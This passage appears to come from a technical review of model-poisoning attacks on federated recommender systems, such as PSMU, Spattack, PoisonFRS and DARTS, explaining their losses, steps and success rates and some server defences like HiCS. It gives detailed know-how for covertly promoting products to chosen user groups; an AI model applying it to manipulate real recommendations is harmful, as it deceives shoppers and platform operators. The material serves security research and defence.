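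The test may also have left out FedGNN's pseudo-items. In Wu and colleagues' design, every client also sends random gradients for 1,000 items it hasn't rated. The paper doesn't mention these and counts only clients that interacted with an item. If they were included, an average film in MovieLens-100K would receive about 560 random gradients in addition to its 59 real ones, and 105 attackers would be a small minority.

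### How much pseudo-items dilute an attack

FeSoG's honest clients also send updates for items they haven't rated, so an attacker has to outnumber more than the real raters. Liu and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000 pseudo-items per client. If every client trains once, and 60% of the ratings are in the training set, an average item receives this many honest updates, counting both ratings and pseudo-items:

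| Pseudo-items per client | Filmtrust | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 452 | 71 | 71 |

With ten pseudo-items, the setting in the main attack tests, dilution hardly matters on Ciao or Epinions, because three malicious clients that agree on an item can still outnumber the honest updates. With 100 pseudo-items, an attacker would need nine such clients, and with 1,000, about 72, which is 1% of Ciao's users. Pseudo-items could force an attacker to control a large share of all clients only on Filmtrust, which has a small catalogue.

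Honest pseudo-item updates also give only weak protection. They can keep an attacker from controlling a median, but they pull the prediction towards the nearest whole number, not towards the user's real opinion. A median dominated by them would block much of what the item's few real raters contribute. More pseudo-items also made FeSoG less accurate on Ciao and Epinions.

Liu and colleagues found that FedGNN's error on Filmtrust rose at first as they added pseudo-items, then fell once each client had more than 500. They explain that with fewer than 2,000 films, the random gradients that different users sent for their pseudo-items began to cancel out. This cancellation would take far more pseudo-items on a catalogue the size of Ciao's.

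### Which explanation fits better?

Sparse aggregation easily explains the backdoor. Every malicious client attacked the same ten items, so even if only 10% of Ciao's clients were malicious, each of those items would get about 730 malicious updates and two or three honest ones. The filters kept the model accurate, which also suggests that the server compared updates item by item. If the trimmed mean had included all the clients that sent zeros, it would have dropped nearly every honest update to an obscure item as an extreme value.

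Adversarial Mode is harder to explain just by fake updates outnumbering honest ones, because its clients don't agree on a short list of targets. If 30% of clients were malicious and spread their fake ratings at random over Ciao's catalogue, they would send only about 0.2 fake updates per item in a full pass, compared with 1.6 honest ones.

Within a single round, however, a malicious update is usually the only one its target item receives. A batch of 128 clients would include about 90 honest ones, each training on roughly 33 items, so only about 3% of Ciao's items would receive an honest update. An item-by-item filter would have nothing to compare most of the fake updates with. Honest raters could repair the damage in later rounds, but many obscure items have only one or two raters in the training data, or none.

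On Filmtrust, the average item would receive about one honest update per round, so the attack should have been weaker there than on Ciao. The error rose by a larger percentage on Filmtrust, but by a smaller share of the rating scale, which is wider on Filmtrust. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the attack was weaker there.

Sparse aggregation is the better-supported explanation overall, because Spattack worked on a system with no pseudo-items and the median failed earlier on sparser data. But it may not be the main cause of the damage to FeSoG. Adversarial Mode also poisons the network weights that all clients share, which neither explanation covers, and 30% of the clients can do a lot of harm through those weights without outnumbering the honest clients.

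A few changes to the original experiment would separate these causes. One is to have honest clients stop using pseudo-items while malicious clients keep sending fakes. The damage should then fall sharply if honest sampling spreads it, and stay the same or grow if sparse aggregation is responsible. Another is to measure the error for each item, since sparse aggregation should do the most damage to items with few raters. A third is to let malicious clients poison only the item embeddings, as in the second FedGNN experiment, which would show how much of the harm comes through the shared weights.

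To test whether honest clients spread the damage, the researchers could also stop the attack halfway through training. In the Spattack experiments, attacks that started early did the most damage, but none stopped before training ended. If honest clients do spread the damage, FeSoG's error should keep rising after the attackers leave. Otherwise, it should start to fall, first for the items that many people have rated.

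## Promoting an item to everyone with made-up users in Fed-LightGCN

FeSoG, unusually, sends every client a table of all users' embeddings. Most federated recommenders keep each user's embedding on that user's phone, so a seller with a rewritten app can see the supplement's embedding but not those of the people they want to reach. In *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems*, Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) make up users to stand in for the real ones. Their attack, PSMU (Poisoning with Synthetic Malicious Users), tries to put a chosen item in every user's recommendations. They tested it on Fed-LightGCN, a federated version of LightGCN, and on Fed-NCF, which doesn't use a graph.

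### How a client invents a user

In each round, the server sends the selected clients the item embeddings and the weights of a shared network that scores items. A malicious client then does the following:

1. It picks 30 items at random, leaving out the target, and treats them as its user's likes.
2. It starts from a random user embedding and trains only that embedding on the invented likes. The result is a plausible embedding for someone with this history.
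3. It finds the items the model ranks highest for the invented user. It adds likely substitutes for the target, which are items with similar embeddings and fairly high predicted scores.
4. It computes how the target's embedding and the shared network should change to lift the target above all these competitors, and uploads those gradients. It sends nothing for any other item, which helps keep the rest of the recommendations accurate.

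The loss in the last step is

*L* = Σᵤ Σₜ Σⱼ σ(*r*ᵤⱼ − *r*ᵤₜ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The sums run over the invented users *u*, the target items *t* and the competitors *j*, and *r* is a predicted score. Each term shrinks as the target's predicted score rises relative to one competitor's. Each time the server selects the client, the client draws a new set of 30 items, so a few phones can imitate many users during training.

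PSMU is model poisoning, even though it starts from invented ratings. The client uses those ratings only to find a user embedding, then computes its upload from a different loss. Someone with only a login could enter the same 30 ratings, but the app would train on them in the usual way and do nothing to promote the target.

Yuan and colleagues measure success with the exposure ratio (ER@K). For each target item, they take the real users who have never interacted with it and calculate the share whose top K recommendations include it, then average over all the targets. The ratio jumps whenever a target enters or leaves a user's top K, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly, and the loss above serves as a smooth substitute.

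### Why random profiles are good enough

Recommender systems tend to give popular items high scores for almost everyone, because those items appear in so many users' training data. An attacker who can't see individual tastes can exploit this popularity bias. In *PipAttack*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed that the bias is easy to find in a federated model. They trained a small classifier to sort items into three levels of popularity from their embeddings alone, and it reached an F1 score above 0.8 (1 is perfect). Moving an obscure item's embedding towards those of popular items should therefore raise its score for most people.

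Yuan and colleagues checked whether random profiles capture this bias by comparing the ten items recommended most often to invented users with the ten recommended most often to real users. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. For both recommenders, it was 0.82 on MovieLens-1M, where nine of the ten items matched (9/11), and 1.0 on Amazon Digital Music.

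These figures compare two groups, so individual users could still get quite different lists even if the same ten items were the most common in both groups. The perfect match on Amazon may also partly reflect a poor recommender, since its top-20 hit rate there stayed below 2%. A model that has learned little about individual taste will tend to recommend the same bestsellers to both real and made-up users.

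In the three-shopper graph, one invented user can raise the supplement's predicted rating for everyone. Suppose a malicious client invents a user who likes the cane and the blood-pressure monitor. The graph step gives this user the embedding (2, 0.5), the same as Ada's. If the attack adds half of this embedding to the supplement's, moving it from (0, 2) to (1, 2.25), the predicted rating rises from 1 to 3.1 for Ada, from 3 to 4.4 for Ben, and from 2 to 3.3 for Cara. All three ratings rise because the shoppers' embeddings point in broadly similar directions.

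### Six phones and sixteen phones

Yuan and colleagues chose the least popular items as targets and started the attack in the eighth epoch, or pass through training. With 0.1% of clients malicious, PSMU put the targets in every user's top five within three epochs on both recommenders. That was 6 clients on MovieLens-1M and 16 on Amazon. It also reached everyone with 1% and 10%. They then tried smaller numbers, and these were enough to reach everyone:

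| | Fed-NCF | Fed-LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (6,040 users) | 3 clients (0.05%) | 2 clients (0.03%) |
| Amazon Digital Music (16,566 users) | 12 clients (0.07%) | 4 clients (0.02%) |

Four was the smallest number they tried on Amazon, so Fed-LightGCN might need even fewer there.

In the same experiment, false ratings did not raise the target's exposure on either recommender. In one comparison attack, 0.1% of users were fake accounts that interacted with the target and some random items, and the app trained on this data normally. This directly tests false ratings on a federated graph recommender, although 6 or 16 accounts with random filler items make a very weak attack.

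The number of malicious clients explains PSMU's success less well than it explains Spattack's. For every item a user has interacted with, an honest client in these recommenders also trains on four the user hasn't, and treats those four as dislikes. If clients choose those items at random, an obscure item gets about 46 honest updates per epoch on Amazon and roughly 800 on MovieLens. Honest clients therefore heavily outnumbered malicious ones, even among the clients updating the target item.

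However, most of those honest updates are tiny at first. With the loss these recommenders use, the correction for a disliked item is proportional to its predicted probability. If that probability is 0.001, the corrections from 800 honest clients add up to about the same as the correction from one client whose prediction is wrong by 0.8. The honest corrections grow as the target's score rises, so PSMU probably also relies on large gradients. When Yuan and colleagues limited the length of each client's uploaded gradient, an attack with 0.1% malicious clients reached at most 10% of Fed-NCF's users on MovieLens and none on Amazon. On Fed-LightGCN, the attack still reached every user under the same limit.

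An ER@5 of 1 is also more exposure than most sellers would want. The supplement would appear for teenagers and older shoppers alike, and an operator with a few test accounts would see the same obscure product in the top five recommendations for every one.

### What the graph adds

Fed-LightGCN was easier to attack than Fed-NCF in nearly every comparison. Attacking it took fewer malicious clients, and limiting uploads didn't protect it. With 0.1% of clients malicious, an earlier attack called A-hum reached about 23% of Fed-NCF's users on MovieLens but all of Fed-LightGCN's. Needing two malicious clients instead of three means little by itself, but the other differences are large.

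The graph can't spread false ratings between users here because Yuan and colleagues run the graph step only once, and only on each client's own data. Their two recommenders have embeddings of the same size and the same kind of scoring network, so the graph step is probably the main difference between them.

The graph step may help the attacker by making users more alike. On a phone with *n* items, each item's only neighbour is the user, so LightGCN adds up the *n* item embeddings and divides by √*n*. If each embedding is the sum of a part common to all items and an individual part that varies at random, this makes the common part √*n* times as long, while the individual parts largely cancel and their total stays about as long as one of them.

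If the common part is a fifth as long as the individual part, two items have a cosine similarity of 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But an invented user with 30 random items and a real user with 132, the average in the MovieLens training data, have a similarity of 0.68. The true similarity could be lower, because real people don't choose items at random and the full method also mixes in an embedding learned for each user. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit their results because the graph step also makes user embeddings longer, so a small movement of the target has a larger effect on predictions.

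*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) reports that, on a central server, fake profiles designed on a substitute LightGCN model worked exceptionally well against LightGCN itself, and attributes this to patterns that span several steps of the graph. A phone with one user's ratings has no such patterns to exploit, so the extra exposure in Fed-LightGCN must have another cause. The Fed-LightGCN tests also can't show how much more exposed a system like FedGNN would be, which adds other people's embeddings to the local graph.

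Yuan and colleagues' Fed-LightGCN also has a shared scoring network, whereas ordinary LightGCN uses a dot product. Malicious clients can poison this network too, so a plain LightGCN might be harder to attack.

### Other ways to guess what people like

PSMU is one of several attacks that promote an item without seeing users' embeddings. They differ mainly in what they use instead.

PipAttack trains its classifier on public popularity data, such as music charts or sales figures. The malicious clients then move the target item's embedding until the classifier puts it in the most popular group, while keeping their gradients close to normal ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the target item reached every user's top five when 10% of clients were malicious on MovieLens and 5% on Amazon phone products.

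In *FedRecAttack*, Rong, Ye and colleagues (2022) assume that a small share of interactions is public, for example as reviews or follows. The attacker combines these with the shared item embeddings to estimate each user's embedding. With 1% of interactions public and 5% of clients malicious, the attack put its target items in the top five recommendations for 94% to 98% of users on three datasets, but it reached no users when no interactions were public.

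Rong and colleagues introduced A-ra and A-hum and tested them on federated NCF. A-ra draws random user embeddings from a normal distribution and raises the target's score for them. A-hum first adjusts the random embeddings to represent users who would dislike the target, because honest clients who treat the target as disliked are the hardest to overcome. With 0.1% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M, A-hum's top-five exposure peaked at 100% and ended at 57%, while A-ra's peaked at 45% and ended at 23%.

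PoisonFRS, the attack in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, does no training. It assumes that most items are unpopular, so the average item embedding should resemble that of an unpopular item. It therefore picks the five items with the lowest dot product with that average, averages their embeddings and multiplies the result by ten. In every round, the malicious clients push the target item's embedding towards this point. They also push up to 59 other items back towards their earlier embeddings, so that honest clients' training doesn't lift those items above the target.

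PIECK identifies popular items by finding which embeddings change most between rounds. One version moves the target item's embedding towards those of the popular items. The other uses the popular items' embeddings as stand-ins for user embeddings, since training gives the two sets of embeddings similar distributions.

| Attack | Knowledge needed beyond the shared model | Tested on a graph model? |
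|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Which items are popular | No, only NCF and matrix factorisation |
| FedRecAttack | About 1% of real interactions | No, only NCF and matrix factorisation |
| A-ra | None | No, only NCF and matrix factorisation |
| A-hum | None | Yes, Fed-LightGCN, in the PSMU tests |
| PSMU | None | Yes, Fed-LightGCN |
| PoisonFRS | None; uses only item embeddings | No |
| PIECK | None; infers popular items during training | No, only NCF and matrix factorisation |

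Zhang and colleagues describe PipAttack as applicable to graph-based recommenders, but they didn't try it on one.

### How the attacks compare now

*Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, the 2025 paper that introduced PIECK, compares five of these attacks with 5% of clients malicious. These are the shares of users with a target in their top ten when the recommender used matrix factorisation:

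| | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Amazon Digital Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ra | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| A-hum | 31% | 13% | 27% |
| PipAttack | 26% | 17% | 45% |
| FedRecAttack | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| PIECK, moving the target | 87% | 90% | 50% |
| PIECK, popular items as users | 93% | 98% | 72% |

The comparison puts PipAttack and FedRecAttack at a disadvantage, because the researchers withheld the popularity data and public interactions that these attacks need. In the FedRecAttack paper's tests, with 1% of interactions public, the attack put the promoted item in the top ten for 95% of users on one MovieLens dataset and 97% on the other. PIECK's main advantage is therefore that it needs less information.

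On NCF, every attack in the table except FedRecAttack reached 100% on all three datasets. The paper suggests that NCF's shared scoring network makes it easy to poison. A-ra's results fit this explanation well, since it had almost no effect when the recommender lacked such a network and succeeded completely when it had one.

PSMU wasn't in that comparison, and results for it elsewhere conflict. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* tested it on four datasets and found no effect with up to 0.5% of clients malicious, or even with 10% on Yelp. PoisonFRS put the promoted item in the top five recommendations of 72% of Yelp users with only 0.03% of clients malicious, and of at least 98% of users on the other three datasets.

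Sparse data, which the paper gives as the reason for PSMU's failure, can't be the whole explanation. In Yuan and colleagues' Amazon data, users had interacted with only 0.09% of the items, which is sparser than any of the four datasets on which PSMU failed. In MovieLens-10M, one of those four, the share was 1.3%.

The recommender is a more likely reason. In the PoisonFRS experiments it shared only item embeddings, whereas both of Yuan and colleagues' recommenders also shared a scoring network. But Yuan and colleagues' defence stopped PSMU by filtering only the item gradients, so the network probably wasn't the only cause. Running PSMU on Fed-LightGCN with a plain dot product would help settle the question. Until someone does, PSMU's results on Fed-LightGCN are weak evidence about other graph recommenders.

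Newer attacks still depend on guessing at users or adapting to the server. Yan and colleagues approximate the embeddings of a chosen group of users instead of all users. HidAttack, by Mi and colleagues, chooses its gradients during training with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error.

### Popular fillers help ordinary accounts too

Popularity bias can also help an attacker who only enters ratings. Bestseller lists are public, and anyone with a log-in can rate the products on them. In the FedRecAttack experiments, Rong and colleagues included fake accounts that rated the targets and about 30 items in total. The accounts either chose their fillers at random or rated the most popular items. These are the shares of users who then had a target in their top five:

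| | 3% fake users | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, random fillers | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Steam, popular fillers | 21% | 72% | 83% |
| MovieLens-1M, random fillers | 0% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| MovieLens-1M, popular fillers | 0.4% | 4% | 14% |

The popular fillers made a very large difference on Steam, where 5% fake accounts means about 190. A fake account that rates bestsellers gets an embedding close to those of many real users, so its normal training updates push the target item towards those users. The same approach was much weaker on MovieLens-1M, where items have many more ratings from real users. On the smaller MovieLens-100K, it reached only 0.3% of users even with 10% fake accounts.

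*Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* found a similar effect on Yelp. Its "bandwagon" accounts drew a tenth of their filler items from the popular items and the rest at random, then trained normally. The attack had no effect with 1% fake users, but it put the promoted item in the top five recommendations of 43% of real users with 5% fake users and 62% with 10%.

On sparse data, knowing the bestsellers was enough for an attack with false ratings to work. This weakens the argument that such attacks can't do much harm in a federated recommender because the attacker can't see other people's ratings. However, the attacker needed far more accounts than PSMU or PoisonFRS, and neither experiment used a graph. Popular fillers might work even better on Fed-LightGCN, because the graph step would build the fake account's embedding directly from the bestsellers it had rated.

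## Steering one group of users and leaving the rest alone

The supplement seller wants to reach older shoppers, but PSMU would also show the supplement to teenagers. *Phantom Subgroup Poisoning* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents Spattack, which is designed to raise an item's rank for a chosen group and lower it for everyone else. Spattack is model poisoning because its malicious clients change their local training and uploads. An unrelated attack that spoils whole models is also called Spattack.

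### Choosing a group by its purchases

A federated recommender doesn't tell its clients who is old, or who bought what. The attacker instead picks a few items, such as a cane and a common medication, and treats everyone who has interacted with all of them as the target group. (The published formula has its subset sign reversed. Read literally, it would select people who had interacted with nothing else.)

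Earlier attacks on central recommenders chose their groups in similar ways. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) targets users who gave four or five stars to every selected item. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) targets everyone who bought a particular item, such as a shoe. That attacker doesn't know who the buyers are either, so they invent a user who has bought only that item and aim the attack at that user.

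Purchases are a rough guide to age. Someone who buys a cane for a parent may end up in the group, while a healthy 80-year-old may not. The choice of items also matters, because bestsellers hardly distinguish the group from other users and obscure items leave few people in it. Yan and colleagues measured exposure in groups based on items, so their experiments can't show how well purchases identify older people.

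### Inventing members and outsiders

In each round, a malicious client receives the current item embeddings and the weights of the network that scores items. The approximation stage uses these to invent embeddings for members of the group and for outsiders:

1. The client averages the embeddings of the chosen items and adds the items most similar to that average. A list with a cane and a blood-pressure monitor might gain a pill organiser. Yan and colleagues call this clustering, though it is really a nearest-neighbour search.
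2. It trains an embedding *m* for an invented member who likes everything on the longer list and dislikes the supplement. As in A-hum, the dislike makes *m* stand for people who would be hard to win over.
3. It trains an embedding *o* for an invented outsider who likes random items from the rest of the catalogue.
4. While training both, it pushes them apart whenever they are closer than a set distance δ. Real members and outsiders have many items in common, so without this contrastive step their stand-ins tend to overlap.

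The loss for this stage is

*L*₁ = −Σᵢ log *r*(*m*, *i*) − Σₜ log(1 − *r*(*m*, *t*)) − Σⱼ log *r*(*o*, *j*) + ½ max(0, δ − ‖*m* − *o*‖)²

Here *r* is the predicted probability that a user will interact with an item. The sums run over the listed items *i*, the target items *t* and the outsider's random items *j*. In practice, each client invents several members and several outsiders.

In the promotion stage, the client keeps these embeddings fixed. It computes gradients for the target item's embedding and the shared network from a second loss, then uploads them:

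*L*₂ = −*a* Σₜ log *r*(*m*, *t*) − *b* Σₜ log(1 − *r*(*o*, *t*)) + *αS*

The first term raises the supplement's score for members, and the second lowers it for outsiders. *S* is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the supplement and each listed item, so reducing it makes the supplement's embedding resemble a cane's. The constant *α* sets the weight of this alignment.

A small example shows what the second term does. Suppose a member's embedding is (2, 1), an outsider's is (1, 2), and predictions are simple dot products. Moving the supplement by (0.72, 0.36), in the direction of the member's embedding, raises the member's prediction by 1.8 and the outsider's by 1.44. Moving it by (1.2, −0.6) raises the member's prediction by the same amount but leaves the outsider's unchanged. The prediction for a real user halfway between them, at (1.5, 1.5), still rises by 0.9. The selective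 move is about 1.7 times as long, so a server that limits the size of updates might hinder it more.

### Weights that favour reach

The weights *a* and *b* change during training. In epoch *k* of *T*, they are

*a* = 1 + *γₘ*(*k*/*T*)² and *b* = 1 − *γₒ*(*k*/*T*)²

with *γₘ* = *Rₘ* / (*Rₘ* + *Rₒ*), where *Rₘ* and *Rₒ* are the target's average positions in the invented members' and outsiders' recommendation lists. *γₒ* is presumably the same fraction with *Rₒ* on top. The (*k*/*T*)² factor keeps both weights near 1 early in training, when the rankings are still unreliable.

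Suppose that in the last epoch the supplement is in position 900 for members and 100 for outsiders, the opposite of what the seller wants. The promotion weight is then 1.9 and the demotion weight 0.9. If the supplement is instead in position 10 for members and 990 for outsiders, the weights are 1.01 and 0.01. Because the promotion weight is always at least 1 and the demotion weight at most 1, promoting the supplement to members takes priority over keeping it away from outsiders when the two aims conflict.

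### How many outsiders see the item

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a similar problem in classifiers. They measured the loss of accuracy on a chosen subpopulation separately from the loss for everyone else, which they called "collateral" damage. With 126 poisoned examples, they made an image classifier mislabel 74% of one subpopulation, while its accuracy on other images stayed about the same.

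Recommendation accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's effect on outsiders, because the supplement can appear fifth in an outsider's list without displacing anything they wanted. Yan and colleagues instead calculated the exposure ratio separately for members and outsiders. Their main tests used NCF with eight-dimensional embeddings on two film datasets, MovieLens-100K and MovieLens-1M, and one video game dataset, Steam. They made 0.1% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M (six clients) and 0.2% on MovieLens-100K (about two) and Steam (seven or eight). The table gives the exposure ratio inside the group, then outside it.

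| | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack, top five | 100%; 14.0% | 100%; 100% | 0%; 0% |
| A-hum, top five | 100%; 13.9% | 100%; 100% | 100%; 9.6% |
| PSMU, top five | 100%; 34.8% | 100%; 32.0% | 1.6%; 0% |
| PIECK, popular items as users, top five | 100%; 16.0% | 100%; 58.4% | 27.9%; 0.3% |
| Spattack, top five | 100%; 6.3% | 100%; 3.8% | 100%; 6.3% |
| Spattack, top ten | 100%; 38.4% | 100%; 12.3% | 100%; 57.7% |

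Spattack was the only attack to reach the whole group on all three datasets while keeping top-five exposure outside it below 7%. But the groups were tiny. Yan and colleagues tried groups of 30, 7 and 2 people on MovieLens-100K, and the percentages in the table fit the group of 7. On Steam, the percentages fit a group of 61. At those sizes, Spattack put the item in the top five for more outsiders than members, 59 against 7 on MovieLens-100K and 232 against 61 on Steam.

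Attacks that ignored the group also reached a larger share of its members than of outsiders in several tests, so Spattack's design doesn't explain all of the difference. On Steam, A-hum reached 61 members and 354 outsiders, the same as Spattack. The two attacks differed much more on MovieLens-1M, where A-hum reached everyone.

Longer recommendation lists weaken the separation further. With top-ten lists on Steam, Spattack reached 2,131 outsiders, more than half of all players. PIECK reached 47 of the 61 members but only 151 outsiders.

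Yan and colleagues combine the two exposures into one score by averaging the share of members reached and the share of outsiders not reached. An attack that reaches no one scores 50%, as does one that reaches everyone. Spattack scores about 97% or 98% in the top five on every dataset, but in the top ten on Steam it scores 71% and PIECK scores 86%. Because the score gives seven members the same total weight as 935 outsiders, it can be high even when most of the exposure goes to outsiders.

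### Which parts of the attack make it selective

The researchers also removed parts of Spattack one at a time. These are the top-five exposures inside and outside the group:

| | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100%; 3.8% | 100%; 6.3% |
| Without pushing *m* and *o* apart | 28.2%; 0.05% | 19.7%; 0.08% |
| Without the extra related items | 100%; 4.8% | 100%; 8.2% |
| Without aligning the target with listed items | 100%; 5.6% | 83.6%; 5.0% |
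| Without adaptive weights | 28.2%; 0.08% | 0%; 0% |

The contrastive step and the adaptive weights made the attack far stronger but increased spillover. Without the contrastive step, the attack on Steam reached 12 members and only 3 outsiders. A seller who cared more about going unnoticed than about reaching every older shopper might prefer this weaker version. Finding more related items, however, modestly reduced spillover on both datasets.

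Yan and colleagues say the contrastive step helps by separating the groups better. This would explain the higher exposure inside the targeted group, but not the rise outside it. Pushing the invented embeddings apart may also make them more extreme than those of real users, so the attack moves the target item further and reaches real users between the groups. The researchers do find that too large a δ weakens the attack because, they suggest, the embeddings lose their original meaning.

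### Does it work on a graph recommender?

NCF has no graph, but Yan and colleagues also ran Spattack on FedGNN's framework, using MovieLens-100K. The target item reached the top five recommendations for 95.3% of the targeted group and 6.9% of other users, almost the same as on NCF. This is the most direct evidence that an attacker can steer one group in a federated graph recommender, though it comes from a single small dataset.

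The method also works on FedGNN because it needs only the item embeddings and shared weights, which FedGNN sends to its clients. Spillover barely rose in this test, although the graph step could have made the groups harder to separate, since averaging many items makes users look more alike. Spillover might rise more on a service where users have rated hundreds of the same items.

An attacker on FedGNN might not need to invent the target group's members, because a client that falsely claims to have rated a cane receives the embeddings of real cane buyers. If a cane is the only chosen item, those buyers are the target group as Spattack defines it.

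### What filters do to the spillover

Yan and colleagues tested six server rules against Spattack on NCF. The table again shows top-five exposure inside and outside the group. The size limit shortens any update longer than a set length, Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks safest, and Bulyan combines Krum with a form of trimmed mean.

| | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
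|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100%; 6.3% | 100%; 3.8% | 100%; 6.3% |
| Size limit | 100%; 16.6% | 60.4%; 1.4% | 32.8%; 0.7% |
| Median | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% | 100%; 41.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 85.7%; 5.1% | 100%; 6.0% | 100%; 6.3% |
| Krum | 76.5%; 0.9% | 100%; 9.6% | 100%; 49.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 100%; 6.8% | 89.7%; 2.6% | 10.0%; 3.9% |
| Bulyan | 100%; 6.8% | 76.9%; 3.2% | 91.2%; 6.2% |

(A group of seven can't produce Krum's 76.5%, so some entries may contain errors.)

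Median aggregation stopped the attack on both film datasets but failed on Steam, as expected when far fewer users rate each item. It also reduced the share of users whose held-out item appeared in their top ten recommendations, from about 8% to between 6% and 7% on all three datasets.

On Steam, the promoted item still reached the whole target group when the median or Krum was used, but exposure outside the group rose from 6% to 42% with the median and to 50% with Krum. Yan and colleagues suggest that filters can discard the few honest updates for an item, so that the malicious ones dominate. The attack would then be easier for the operator to notice, but many more customers would see the item.

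### One person or a whole group

The FeSoG backdoor and Spattack make very different demands on an attacker:

| | One user, FeSoG backdoor | A group, Spattack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | The target's embedding, and which one it is | A few items that members have in common |
| Malicious clients | Share not stated for these tests; 10% to 50% in the general set-up | 0.1% or 0.2% in the main tests |
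| Effect on the target | 28 of 30 predictions within the model's usual error of the forged rating | Item in every member's top five |
| Leak to other users | No measurement of the target items' ratings | Item in the top five for 4% to 6% of outsiders |
| Overall accuracy | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

The effects in the third row aren't directly comparable, since one is measured in predicted ratings and the other in ranking position. But Spattack needs much less information. A seller can guess what older people buy, whereas the attack in *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* needs the server to share every user's embedding.

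The two aims also overlap. Each extra item the attacker requires shrinks the group, and one of the groups on MovieLens-100K had only two people. If a target had publicly reviewed enough unusual products, an attacker might be able to use those products to single them out without access to their embedding. Spattack would still spread some of the promotion to people with similar tastes, and the wider list of related items would make the targeting even less precise.

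The backdoor's loss does not stop the target items from rising for users outside the target group. An attacker could add a demotion term like Spattack's, using the real embeddings of those users from FeSoG's table. This might considerably reduce the unintended promotion, at least for users whose embeddings differ clearly from the target group's.

Neither attack would be obvious from the model's accuracy. On MovieLens-100K, 8.2% of users had their held-out film in the top ten under Spattack, compared with 8.4% under attacks that failed to promote anything, a difference of two people. On MovieLens-1M, accuracy was slightly higher under Spattack than under the attacks that promoted nothing.

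An operator could learn more from test accounts. The item appeared in the top five for 6.3% of outsiders, so ten randomly chosen accounts outside the group would have about a 48% chance of showing it at least once. But an operator could easily dismiss one odd product in one account, and the alignment step gives the supplement an embedding like those of other health products. A-hum, by contrast, put the item in every outsider's top five on MovieLens-1M, so all ten accounts would show it.

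### Recommenders that predict the next item

Some recommenders use the order of a person's choices to predict what they will pick next. *DARTS* (Qin, Luo and Chu, 2025) attacks federated versions of two such recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec. Each malicious client finds the item in its own user's history that most affects the target item's score and replaces it with a similar item that raises the score. The client then trains the model to predict the target, while pulling the target's embedding towards those of the items in the original history.

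With 0.1% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M, DARTS put the target item in the top ten for 99.8% of SASRec users. The top-five figure is 88.9% in one table of the paper and 98.9% in two others. BERT4Rec was much harder to attack. With the same share of malicious clients, the item reached the top five for only 0.07% of BERT4Rec users, and raising that share to 1% brought the figure to 95%. Qin and colleagues attribute this resistance to BERT4Rec's use of items on both sides of a gap in the history, which they say helps it correct for a misleading item.

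These figures probably overstate what people would see, because the researchers ranked the target against only 1,000 randomly drawn items. A top-five place in that sample corresponds to roughly a top-20 place among MovieLens-1M's 3,706 films. The attack also cut SASRec's hit rate on that dataset from 10.6% to 9.3%, a larger loss than Spattack caused. Fake accounts that interacted with the target and random items never got it into the top 20 on either model.

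DARTS shows that targeted promotion also works on next-item recommenders, but it promotes the item to everyone. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) promotes an item only after a trigger, such as a popular product the person has just viewed. The paper tests this attack on a centralized recommender that generates an item's identifier piece by piece. The attack is data poisoning because the attacker can only add false histories and look at the resulting recommendations.

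In the simplest test, false histories made up 1% of the training data. Each contained random items, then the trigger, then the target. The share of users who had the target in their top ten after the trigger rose by 43 percentage points on industrial products, 34 on office products and 10 on short videos. False histories without the trigger raised that share by at most 1.3 points.

A seller with ordinary accounts could try something similar in a federated system by having each account view a cane and then the supplement. The unmodified app would link the two products, but the seller couldn't make it lower the supplement's score for younger shoppers. How often they would be shown the supplement is also unclear. AlignPoison measures the effect on other recommendations by checking whether people whose history doesn't end with a trigger still get the item they wanted. The supplement could appear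 in many of their lists without changing that result.

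## Defences tested against these attacks

Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLAME all compare clients' updates with one another, which works badly when only a few honest clients have rated an item. Defences built for recommenders are meant to limit an attack without relying on honest clients to outnumber the attackers, or to detect it from the ratings.

### Limiting how far an item can move

Yuan and colleagues designed HiCS (hierarchical gradient clipping with sparsified updating) to stop their own attack, PSMU. It runs on the server and processes only the gradients for item embeddings:

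1. The server shortens any client's set of item gradients that exceeds a maximum length, 1.0 in the experiments.
2. It adds the gradients to a memory bank, which keeps a running total for each item.
3. It takes out the 10% of items with the longest totals and resets their entries in the bank to zero. The other items wait.
4. It shortens any of these totals that is longer than their average, then updates the items.

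On MovieLens-1M, 10% is about 370 items. If 60 malicious clients, or 1% of users, all push the supplement in the same direction as hard as the first step allows, its total has a length of 60. If the other 369 totals each have a length of 2, the average is 2.2, and the server cuts the supplement's total to that length. With 600 malicious clients, the supplement could still move by only 3.6.

Yuan and colleagues tested PSMU against HiCS and partial versions of HiCS. The table gives the highest top-five exposure reached at any point in training. Where the figures for MovieLens-1M and Amazon Digital Music differ, the MovieLens figure comes first.

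| | Fed-NCF, 0.1% malicious | Fed-NCF, 1% or 10% | Fed-LightGCN, 0.1% | Fed-LightGCN, 1% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
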